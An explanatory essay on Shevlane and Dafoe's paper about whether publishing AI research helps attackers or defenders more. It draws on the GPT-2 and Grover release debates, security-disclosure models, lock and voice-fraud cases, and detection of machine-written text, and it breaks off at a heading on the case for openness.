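# "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge": Shevlane and Dafoe on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse

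## What does the paper ask, and which debate prompted it?

Scientists normally publish their results, usually without harm, but some results help people who want to do harm as well as people who want to prevent it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a seven-page paper for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether publishing artificial intelligence (AI) research that people could misuse leads, on balance, to more misuse or less.

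Shevlane and Dafoe then worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Shevlane belonged to the law faculty and Dafoe to the department of politics and international relations. They tentatively argue that publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does in computer security, a field from which AI researchers had borrowed heavily. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

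Shevlane and Dafoe use *security value of disclosure* to mean the net effect of sharing knowledge on harm from misuse, leaving aside all other benefits of openness. Disclosure can mean sharing the basic idea, the detailed results, the code, the training data or the model weights, which are the trained numbers that make an AI model work. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without paying to train it.

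In software, a patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw. In coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a patch, and then publishes the flaw.

### The dispute over GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced a language model named GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the individual weights whose number is the usual measure of a model's size. It had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and, given an opening, could sometimes continue coherently for a page or more. OpenAI feared that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing, so it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a much smaller model with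 a technical paper, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI knew that others could rebuild GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many groups would do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

By May the experiment had become a policy of staged release, which means publishing a model in steps, with the most capable version last. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) recount in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI released a model of 124 million parameters in February, one of 355 million in May and one of 774 million in August. (Early posts give the two smallest as 117 and 345 million, a miscount OpenAI later corrected.) Four research organizations worked with OpenAI during this period, including Cornell University, which studied how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and a center on terrorism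 at the Middlebury Institute, which studied what extremists could do with the model.

Opinion split at once. A post on the site fast.ai the day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), argued for release, though its author did not claim to know the right answer. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a patch. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

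In May 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a fake-news generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The team built it to study machine-written fake news before anyone used it at scale. Given a headline, a web domain and a date, Grover writes the article and can invent an author for it. Human raters scored propaganda written by people at 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and Grover's rewrites of it at 2.42. The team argued for releasing Grover because it was also the best detector of its own articles. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, cost $25,000 to train, plus $10,000 to collect the data.

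Rowan Zellers, a PhD student on the team, argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that a serious adversary could afford the $35,000 and would probably train a larger model, so secrecy would mostly hamper the people working on defenses. In June the team published the code and the smaller models, but it gave the largest model's weights only to research teams that applied, more than 30 of them. Zellers called this vetting "far from ideal" because it took time and his group had made up the rules alone. He wanted the field to agree on norms that would discourage releasing attacks without accompanying defenses. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the largest model's weights became public several months later.

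Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, wanted to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile. After OpenAI's August release, they trained and published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They stressed that neither student had worked on language models before, so a great many other people could do the same.

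This demonstration is weaker than it looks in one respect. The students adapted Grover's published code and kept most of its settings, so GPT-2 was easy to copy partly because of an earlier decision to publish. Not everyone who could copy the model released it, either. In August OpenAI reported conversations with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, at a time when no full-size model was public. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had announced that he would publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Many groups could replicate the model, yet for some months they held back from releasing it. Replication kept getting easier, and Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, described a way to retrain the smallest GPT-2 for $20.

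In September, the software company Salesforce went further and immediately released full-sized versions of a model with 1.63 billion parameters. Users can steer the model's style and subject with keywords, as Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) describe in *CTRL*. Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, had at first criticized OpenAI's delay, saying that such models were not dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe note that when he justified his own team's release, he granted the danger and gave it as a reason for openness. Salesforce argued in *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* that, as in information security, "it is necessary for these tools to be accessible" so that researchers can expose malicious uses and guard against them.

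OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The full model also seemed only slightly more convincing than the 774-million-parameter version. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the smaller model's. Other groups had already published larger models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its staged release schedule to give the field a complete test case.

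The staged release settled little as a test. Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums and found talk of misuse but no sign that anyone was building the tools, and they conceded that states and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. Nine months with no sign of such tools would be expected both if the model was harmless and if the delay worked. Reactions stayed mixed. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body to which OpenAI belonged, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had been "a useful experiment"; Cohen replied that withholding slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommend the tactic but that it can fail. When Stability AI tried it in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, the weights leaked 12 days after the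 first hosted release.

### A vocabulary from computer security

Shevlane and Dafoe were struck that both sides of the debate argued in terms taken from computer security. OpenAI spoke of "responsible disclosure". Zellers appealed to threat modeling, in which security engineers work out what an adversary could do before they design defenses. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe in an interview that people who report software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, and he criticized OpenAI for waiting much longer. In its report, OpenAI ruled out "security through obscurity", which means relying on the secrecy of a system's workings to keep it safe, because the smaller model was already public. OpenAI also mentioned biotechnology as a field with experience of choices about publication, but the debate drew far more on software.

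Shevlane and Dafoe object that the borrowed terms bring in conclusions that favor prompt and full publication. They do not say that these arguments are wrong in the field they come from. Gokaslan's month makes sense for software because the maker spends it writing a patch. Nobody could fix the public's willingness to believe what it reads in the same way, so the comparison cannot show whether nine months was too long or too short.

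Shevlane and Dafoe were in contact with people involved in the debate. OpenAI thanked Dafoe for comments on a draft of the GPT-2 announcement, and he and Shevlane thanked Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, two of OpenAI's authors, for comments on their own paper. They also interviewed Zellers and Gokaslan.

### From the balance of arms to the balance of knowledge

To get away from the software analogy, Shevlane and Dafoe borrowed the concept of the offense-defense balance from the study of war in international relations. Quoting earlier work by Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel, they define it as the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". Scholars have applied the concept to particular technologies, from the machine gun to cyberweapons. They care about the balance because an advantage for the attacker can push states into arms races and preemptive strikes, according to the summary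 of a large literature in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*.

The concept has always had critics, who object that scholars share no definition of the balance and cannot measure it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann responded by defining it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe added that the balance can shift with the level of investment. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through software flaws, growing investment by both sides favors offense when spending is low and defense when it is high.

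Shevlane and Dafoe apply the idea to knowledge. The offense-defense balance of an item of knowledge is how much it helps attackers compared with defenders in a given context. This balance can differ from that of the technology itself. A working method for breaking into a program is purely a tool of attack, yet publishing it may favor defenders if attackers already know the method and the maker can fix the program in a week. The old objection about measurement still applies, since Shevlane and Dafoe offer a structured list of factors without a ratio or units, and they say that measuring and weighing the factors will take much more work.

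### Two forerunners

Others had asked when secrecy is useful. The legal scholar Peter Swire introduced his answer to a mailing list of security researchers in August 2004. Computer experts say "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships", and Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, wanted to know how both could be right.

Swire's model has two variables, how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* sets out the four resulting cases. With open-source software, disclosure helps defenders a good deal and attackers little, and the reverse is true in the military case. Disclosure helps both sides in what Swire calls information sharing, and does little for either in the public domain.

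Swire then explains why computers differ from fortresses. A hidden defense works best against a first attack. An army that walks into a secret minefield cannot calmly try again, but a hacker can easily probe a firewall or a mass-market program thousands of times and learn from every attempt. Such secrets do not last, so hiding them helps little, whereas publishing them brings in more people to make repairs. Swire still considers secrecy useful more often than open-source advocates admit, because disclosure sometimes tips off attackers and sometimes fails to spread the fix.

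Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, took up the same problem for governments facing terrorism. They picture officials and terrorists searching at the same time for weak points, which officials want to protect and terrorists want to attack. Releasing information speeds up both searches. Release is worthwhile when society at large can use the information better than terrorists can, and Shapiro and Siegel find a range of situations where this holds even counting only the effect on terrorism.

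In one of their cases, outside researchers used published data on fingerprint scanners at the US border to show that a terrorist could slip through by degrading the quality of his prints. The researchers also found that scanning more fingers of anyone with poor prints improved the system, even against people who knew how it worked. Publicity can also motivate companies to improve security. The owner of a chemical plant spends too little on protection because he would pay for repairs after an attack but not for most of the harm to the neighbors. Shapiro and Siegel write that official reports on weak defenses at nuclear power plants played a key part in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

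Shevlane and Dafoe keep the structure of both models but take a less favorable view of openness in AI, partly because AI research discloses a different kind of information. Swire, Shapiro and Siegel were mostly concerned with information about a defender's own weaknesses, which the defender can then fix. Publishing a paper on text generation gives people a new capability, and the weaknesses it exposes may be shared by everyone who reads.

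### What the framework leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only intentional harm. They exclude harm from careless use and faulty technology, as well as structural risks, which are harms such as unemployment or military instability that arise from a technology's spread without any one person misusing it.

They also leave out every benefit of publication unrelated to security, such as economic growth, scientific progress and public oversight of research. To train the Brown replication, Gokaslan and Cohen rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished dataset and released it as OpenWebText. People were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). A calculation of security effects would leave out most of that value. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore say that a publication with negative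 security value may still be worth making, and that their framework should be one input to a decision about publication norms.

An appendix extends the reasoning to accidents, which involve negligent users instead of attackers. Examples include a laboratory with poor biosafety and the student who released a computer worm thinking it was harmless. The same questions about who would gain the knowledge and who could respond still apply, but researchers can also repair the technology itself. If a text generator is prone to racist output, its makers can hold it back until they have fixed it.

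An early reader said in *[Link and commentary] The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the paper never mentions global catastrophic or existential risks, and guessed that Shevlane and Dafoe had kept to familiar examples so that a wider audience would take them seriously.

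## What decides whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe want to assess whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more, and how dangerous the knowledge sounds is a poor guide to this. Publishing a burglar's trick does little for burglars if they all use it already, and the warning is of little use to homeowners who can't act on it.

### What attackers gain

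The framework begins with *counterfactual possession*, which means getting the knowledge even if it is never published. The more likely attackers are to get it anyway, the less danger publication adds. They may discover it themselves if they have the expertise and money. In some fields, only people who would never misuse a result could produce it, while in others the attackers include world-class researchers. Attackers may also learn from each other, and if criminals share methods freely, one attacker's discovery can reach all of them. Another research group might also publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe leave this *counterfactual publication* out of the calculation because they want researchers to choose a policy for the whole field.

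The number and skill of potential attackers also matter, so a hazardous fact being easy to discover is a weak argument for publishing it until one knows who might misuse it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) consider such a fact in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, which Shevlane and Dafoe cite. If the threat comes from a few sophisticated groups, scientists can share the fact widely, since those groups probably know it already. If it comes from a large number of unsophisticated people, sharing is risky, because many of them would never have found the fact alone.

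The balance also depends on attackers' ability to use what they read, which Shevlane and Dafoe call *absorption and application capacity*. The lower this capacity is, the safer it is to publish. Part of it is receptiveness, or whether attackers notice and understand the research. Authors can influence this through the amount of detail they give and the channel they choose. Another part is sufficiency, or how much of what an attacker needs is in the paper. Some papers contain all of it, while others are useless without a large investment and much more knowledge. Lewis and colleagues compare such knowledge to a puzzle. The more pieces are still missing, the less hazardous it is to publish one. The most hazardous piece is the hardest to find, which may be a manual technique that no paper describes well.

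Two experiments from 2026 show that help with understanding a subject may not help people apply it, though both tested help from AI models rather than from published papers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who worked without AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory attempting tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet.

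Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants' poor lab skills were also only part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models are more accurate. If so, a paper's sufficiency can change after publication. Attackers and defenders with a good AI model can now fill gaps that would have stopped them in 2020.

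The last part of this factor is transferability, or how easily knowledge made for one side serves the other. The design of a detection system can show an attacker how to avoid detection, which counts against publishing even purely defensive work. Offensive knowledge can also help defenders, which counts in favor of publishing it, but Shevlane and Dafoe use nuclear engineering as an example where it hardly does. If scientists had published their research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better able to protect their own, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a bunker. Civil defense planners need to know the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout, but they can know both without knowing how to make a bomb. Shevlane and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons may deter attack, a benefit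 this comparison leaves out.

### What defenders gain

Counterfactual possession also matters for defenders, since publishing knowledge does little for defense if they would have had it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between two things a publication might give defenders, an insight that helps toward a solution and an alarm about the problem. The alarm is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and the publication reveals one that nobody knew about. It adds little when there is a single obvious way to misuse a technology, because defenders are already worried about it.

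Attackers can learn from other people's concern about a weapon that it is worth trying, and that idea alone can be hazardous. Lewis and colleagues recount that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological program, and that Japan took the Geneva protocol's repudiation of biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought them useful.

Defenders also need to be able to understand and apply research. In 2011 virologists reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between laboratory mammals. Supporters of publication argued that teams monitoring wild strains needed to know which mutations to look for. Opponents feared that publishing the genetic sequences would make a dangerous strain much easier to create. The supporters' argument holds only if monitoring teams can sequence the strains they collect and act on what they find.

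The next factor is the resources for finding solutions, meaning the additional people who will work on the problem because of the publication. The more there are, the stronger the case for publishing. Lewis and colleagues give an example of how secrecy can keep such people away. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize, and withheld its genetic sequence until someone had a treatment. This severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, their tests contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins did not work. Withholding the sequence had probably delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it seemed.

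Having more researchers work on a problem helps defenders only if an effective solution exists. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore consider whether the weakness is superficial or part of the system's foundations, whether defenders can detect an attack, whether detection would be enough, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defense. Their main example is research that helps people make viruses. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and for these, publication loses its main means of protecting people. Publication looks better when scientists could develop a treatment in reasonable time.

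The virus they name is HIV, which still has no vaccine. De Miguel reports in *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time* that no candidate has shown protection in a large trial, and Gray (2026) expects the next efficacy trial to be five or more years away. But Gray also notes that there are now highly effective ways to prevent HIV without a vaccine. An assessor who asked only about vaccines would have judged the virus harder to defend against than it is.

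Drones are hard to defend against because of the sites they attack. Shevlane and Dafoe observed in 2020 that airports and oil facilities had no cheap, effective protection against them. A drone can strike many points on a large site and reach each one by many paths, so defenders can't simply block its way. The war in Ukraine has since supported Shevlane and Dafoe's concern about cost. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that drones first helped Ukraine defend itself against a better-equipped opponent, but once both sides had them, cheap attacks began to force expensive countermeasures.

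### The locksmiths' complaint

The harder it is to get a solution to the people who need it, the weaker the case for publishing, even if the solution is good. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish solutions that one party can impose centrally, such as a change to a website's code, from those that many people must each adopt. Accepting a software update is easy, but buying new hardware or changing social habits is hard. Fixes for software flaws are usually easy to distribute.

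Mechanical locks are hard to fix when someone publishes a flaw in them. Many offices and apartment buildings use locks that open both with their own key and with a master key that opens every door. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, the computer scientist Matt Blaze (2003) warned that anyone with one such lock and its key could work out the master key, usually with fewer than fifty tries at the lock, fewer than ten blank keys and a metal file. He knew of no simple and complete remedy except to give up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that this means losing something useful, and that it is slow because someone has to change locks all over the world by hand.

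Locksmiths were furious about the publication of a method for copying master keys. In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), Blaze reported that most of their letters made two complaints: everyone already knew the method, and it was much too dangerous to publish. He thought the complaints canceled each other out, but both could be true if "everyone" meant locksmiths. Darlington, a former locksmith, wrote in *Master Key Copying Revealed* (2003) that the method was "nothing new" to anyone who had taken the trade association's course on master keys, but it may still have been new to most burglars.

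Blaze's better answer was that the method had long circulated as folklore among students and burglars. He had first shown the work quietly to locksmiths and the police, and he published when he saw signs that the details were spreading underground. The owners of the locks did not know about the method. By his account, the trade had kept the secret for more than half a century without fixing the problem or warning its customers, while lock designs that resist the attack failed in the market because buyers were uninformed.

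Shevlane and Dafoe use this case only to show that a fix can be expensive to spread. Applying all their factors gives a much less clear verdict. Many attackers already had the knowledge and most defenders lacked it, the combination that most favors publishing. Someone choosing new locks also doesn't face the cost of replacing old ones. But Blaze's clear instructions must have reached some people who had never heard the folklore, and most buildings kept their locks. The case for publishing seems stronger, but it depends on how widely burglars knew the method, and Blaze had only scattered evidence of that.

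Shevlane and Dafoe also see a clash of professional cultures here. Computer security researchers like to say that disclosure lets users decide for themselves. According to Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, the prevailing opinion among people who work in physical security was that users are not the best judges of the threats they face. Shevlane and Dafoe think such sayings contain ready-made answers to the questions in their framework. For example, people who appeal to user choice assume that users have an affordable choice.

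### The Goldilocks zone

As an attacker's skill rises, they become more able to use a published result (application capacity), but also more likely to have obtained it without publication (counterfactual possession). A novice cannot apply the result, while a leading laboratory might well have discovered it anyway. Publication therefore makes the most difference to actors in between, who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone".

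They draw the zone as a curve, without numbers. The calculation below is an illustration and is not from their paper. It multiplies an actor's chance of being able to apply a result by the chance that the actor would not have it without publication.

| Actor | Ordinary result | "Einstein" case | "Script kiddie" case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.05 | 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.05 | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.00 |
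| Skilled group | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80 | 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.90 |
| Leading laboratory | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.00 | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 |

The skilled group gains far more than anyone else from the publication of an ordinary result. In what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Einstein case, only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so even a leading laboratory gains from its publication. When a publication includes code that anyone can use, the benefit also extends to script kiddies, unskilled people who run attack code that others wrote.

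These figures are for one actor of each kind. If there were 1,000 novices, 10 skilled groups and one laboratory, publishing the ordinary result would equip 50 novices (1,000 × 0.05), about seven skilled groups and, most likely, no laboratory. The zone shows which kind of actor gains most individually, but the total danger also depends on how many actors there are at each level and how much harm each could do. This is why Lewis and colleagues worry about large numbers of unsophisticated people.

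Commey, who sets out to formalize some of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, reaches an expression of the same form for AI models. An actor's gain from a release is the model's usefulness multiplied by the chance that the actor would still lack an adequate substitute at a given date. He assumes that each actor finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so the chance of still lacking one after *t* years is e^(−λt). In one of his examples, the model is equally useful to both sides, but adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After a year, adversaries gain e^(−0.2), or 0.82, of the model's usefulness and defenders gain e^(−1.5), or 0.22, so adversaries gain almost four times as much. If the rates were swapped, defenders would gain more. Unlike the curve, the formula also includes time. A release adds less for everyone at later dates, because more actors will have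 found a substitute by then.

A single AI publication can contain several kinds of knowledge, each most useful to different actors. A new scientific insight matters most to highly capable actors who had almost reached it themselves. Code matters more to less capable actors, since experts could write their own from the paper. Model weights matter most to people who cannot afford the training, and the more computing power the training takes, the more such people there are. The Brown University students who copied GPT-2 could do so with Grover's published code because Google donated the computing power. Someone with the same skills but without that donation would have needed the weights.

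Leaving out the code or the weights therefore changes who benefits, though perhaps not for long. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a paper published without them often leads other people to build tools that make the research easy to use.

### From factors to a verdict

The framework is a good list of what to find out, but it gives no weights or units for combining the answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two assessors agree that publishing a flaw in a lock will equip 50 more burglars and persuade 1,000 owners to replace their locks. Publication improves security if one new burglar does less harm than 20 new locks prevent. The assessors could disagree about that even if they agreed about every factor in the framework. Shevlane and Dafoe do say that greater potential harm amplifies the effect of publication, so a flaw in Facebook matters more than one in a small website, but this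 doesn't show whether the effect is good or bad.

Commey's model includes the missing exchange rate, defined as the harm that a unit of capability does in an adversary's hands divided by the harm it prevents in a defender's. Even so, the best policy depended on the other assumptions. He compared four ways of releasing a model, from developer-controlled access to weights with almost no restrictions, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each was best in some of them. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of combinations when he kept the assumptions within narrow ranges and in 32.3 percent when he widened them, so the analyst's choice of ranges partly determines which policy comes out best.

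Measurement raises the same difficulty. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on hacking contests in which AI agents attacked each other's systems and defended their own. Under strict definitions of a successful defense, which require the defender to keep its services running, the success rates of defense and of breaking in showed no statistically significant difference. This does not show that the two sides were equal, and the result does not apply to looser definitions that count a patched flaw as a success even if the server crashes.

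Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that assumptions about attackers are often unstated or inconsistent in pre-release assessments of AI models, so assessors may have different attackers in mind. He proposes that evaluators describe the attacker before testing, under six headings that include technical sophistication, money and the time available. This would help in applying the idea of a Goldilocks zone, which depends on the actor being considered, but evaluators would still have to judge how many protected defenders make up for one empowered attacker.

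### Is there a single balance?

A more basic objection is that a whole field has no single offense-defense balance, because a balance exists only between particular opponents with particular aims. A 2026 essay in The Course Correct makes this argument and calls the idea of a single balance the most important misconception about the subject. People often speak as if a field had one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity.

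In the essay's example, an imaginary country that wants half of its mountainous neighbor's territory would have to spend three times as much on attack as the neighbor spends on defense. If it wanted all the territory, the costs might be equal, because the neighbor has too few people to defend everything. If the neighbor could attack for a sixth of what the first country would have to spend on defense, each country would do relatively better by attacking than by defending, even though the first country would have to outspend its neighbor three to one to take half the territory.

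A defense that improves the balance in one conflict can also make another much more dangerous. In the essay's example, the first country builds impenetrable walls. A third country has biological weapons that it never dared to use, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, and the walls remove that fear. The essay concedes that there is no agreed way to add such balances together.

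This criticism doesn't apply to Shevlane and Dafoe's definition, because they define the balance for an item of knowledge within an existing context and expect it to vary from case to case. Their enrichment example even allows for countries that are both attacker and defender, since the same research would have gone to both India and Pakistan. The story of the walls is a bigger problem, because their framework has no way to account for a protection that makes some other attack more attractive.

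The objection has more force when Shevlane and Dafoe turn from single items to AI research as a whole. They acknowledge that AI research varies, then discuss its general properties and conclude that publication has negative security value in "a significant fraction of cases". This can be true even if the balance differs from case to case, as long as a good number of cases favor attackers. But knowing the fraction would require assessing a representative set of publications, which they do not attempt. They rely instead on their argument that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits.

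## Why might AI misuse be harder to defend against than a software flaw?

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that software flaws are unusually easy to deal with. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Many programs then update themselves over the internet, and a repaired website is safe for every visitor at once. Attackers may well find the flaw without help, because programs have a constant supply of flaws and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Publication therefore adds little to what attackers could learn and gives defenders something they can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe think this is a reasonable case for disclosure, at least after the maker has had time to prepare the patch.

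Physical and social systems are usually much harder to change than digital ones. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is especially prone to interfere with social systems because it automates tasks that normally take human intelligence. A program that imitates how people talk, write or play poker can take a person's place in phone calls, emails or online poker games. The weakness it exploits may be an ordinary and useful part of social life.

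### A familiar voice

In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm took a call from someone he believed was his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. Criminals had used AI software to imitate the boss's voice, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), which relied on the firm's insurer. The victim had recognized the slight German accent and, as the security company Sophos reported, the "melody" of the voice.

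Shevlane and Dafoe use the example of faked voices because people rightly treat a voice as strong evidence of who is speaking, and no software update can end that habit. Some AI researchers had suggested simply warning society about fakes, but the public would then have to check everything, and people who learn to distrust fakes may also come to distrust what is true.

In the same case, the fraudsters called again to ask for more money, and the executive refused, The Next Web (2019) reported. A firm can defend itself by requiring staff to call back on a known number before they pay anyone, and staff can still recognize people by voice as before. But each firm has to adopt the rule for itself, and the rule doesn't protect someone who gets a call at home from a supposed grandchild. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that technical, institutional or behavioral solutions will counter many misuses of AI.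 They claim only that social weaknesses will be harder to patch on average.

AI fraud has since become common enough for the FBI to count it. For 2025, the bureau recorded 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). These totals include scams that used fake profiles and identity documents, not just cloned voices. Investment scams made up $632 million of the losses, and the FBI said the true figures could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. PPC Land reports 1,008,597 complaints about all online crime that year, with losses of $20.877 billion. Complaints that mentioned AI therefore made up about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of losses.

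These figures fit Shevlane and Dafoe's argument, since criminals were still profiting from imitation six years after a widely reported warning. But they are weak evidence for anything more, because the FBI had not counted AI separately before, so there is no trend, and we can't tell from the totals whether published research made any of these crimes possible.

### Detecting what a machine wrote

Software might detect fakes that people can't. Zellers and colleagues tested this with Grover, their fake-news generator. They trained detectors on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, then had each one classify articles it had not seen. Guessing would be right half the time. On articles from Grover's largest version, a detector adapted from Grover itself was right 92.0 percent of the time, while BERT-Large, a Google model of a type then widely used for classifying text, was right 73.1 percent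 of the time.

More than half of that lead came from the detector's size. A Grover detector about as large as BERT-Large scored 80.8 percent against the same generator. When the detector was larger than the generator, accuracy exceeded 98 percent. The side that can afford the larger model therefore has the advantage, whether that is a large platform facing a small-time forger or a government targeting a small website.

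A defender facing a new forger also has few examples to learn from. With only a few articles from the largest Grover model, a detector did no better than guessing. When Zellers and colleagues added thousands of articles from a smaller Grover, the detector's accuracy rose to around 78 percent. This is good evidence for publishing generators, because a published model can help defenders detect a stronger one when they have few examples of its output.

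One problem Shevlane and Dafoe raise with relying on detection is that attackers can train against a detector. When the Grover team kept only the generated articles that got past its detector, those articles were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe compare this retraining to a vaccine. They see the result as a reason not to make detectors freely available, which poses a difficulty for Grover because its detector and generator are nearly the same model.

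Detectors are also hard to use in practice. To take invented numbers, suppose a platform receives 10,000 articles, 100 of them machine-written, and its detector is right 92 percent of the time for both human and machine writing. It will catch 92 of the machine-written articles but also flag 792 that people wrote, so nearly nine in ten of its alarms will be false. Even at 99 percent accuracy, half of its alarms would be false. Because of such errors, Zellers and colleagues wanted platforms to scan news articles automatically but keep people involved. Knowing whether a machine wrote an article also doesn't establish whether it is true, and some honest news sites publish machine-written reports.

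Telephone calls are even harder to defend. To catch a cloned voice, someone would have to monitor ordinary conversations, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that in some cases the system would be too expensive for anyone to install.

Grover's percentages are for models from 2019, so they aren't reliable estimates for today's text, and even less so for speech. But false alarms remain a problem at any realistic accuracy, as long as genuine articles and calls greatly outnumber fake ones.

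### Who would have found it anyway?

Publication also helps defenders less if they would have made the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the defender is sometimes a company like Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and spends heavily on preventing misuse. Such a company may be more likely than any attacker to reach an insight independently. Some states may have equally good researchers, but Shevlane and Dafoe want to count all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable. Many outsiders could rebuild a model from a paper even though very few could have come up with the idea behind it.

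I put less weight on this argument than on the one about social habits, because it depends heavily on who the defender is. The energy firm was not going to invent speech synthesis, and a paper on it would have been useful to the firm only as a warning. A company whose researchers could make a discovery also may not assign them to look for it. University teams that work on detection may learn a lot from a paper even if Facebook learns nothing.

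Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary. They argue that publication appears to do less for security in AI than in software. They are more tentative in claiming that publishing AI research does net harm in a significant fraction of cases.

### The case for openness

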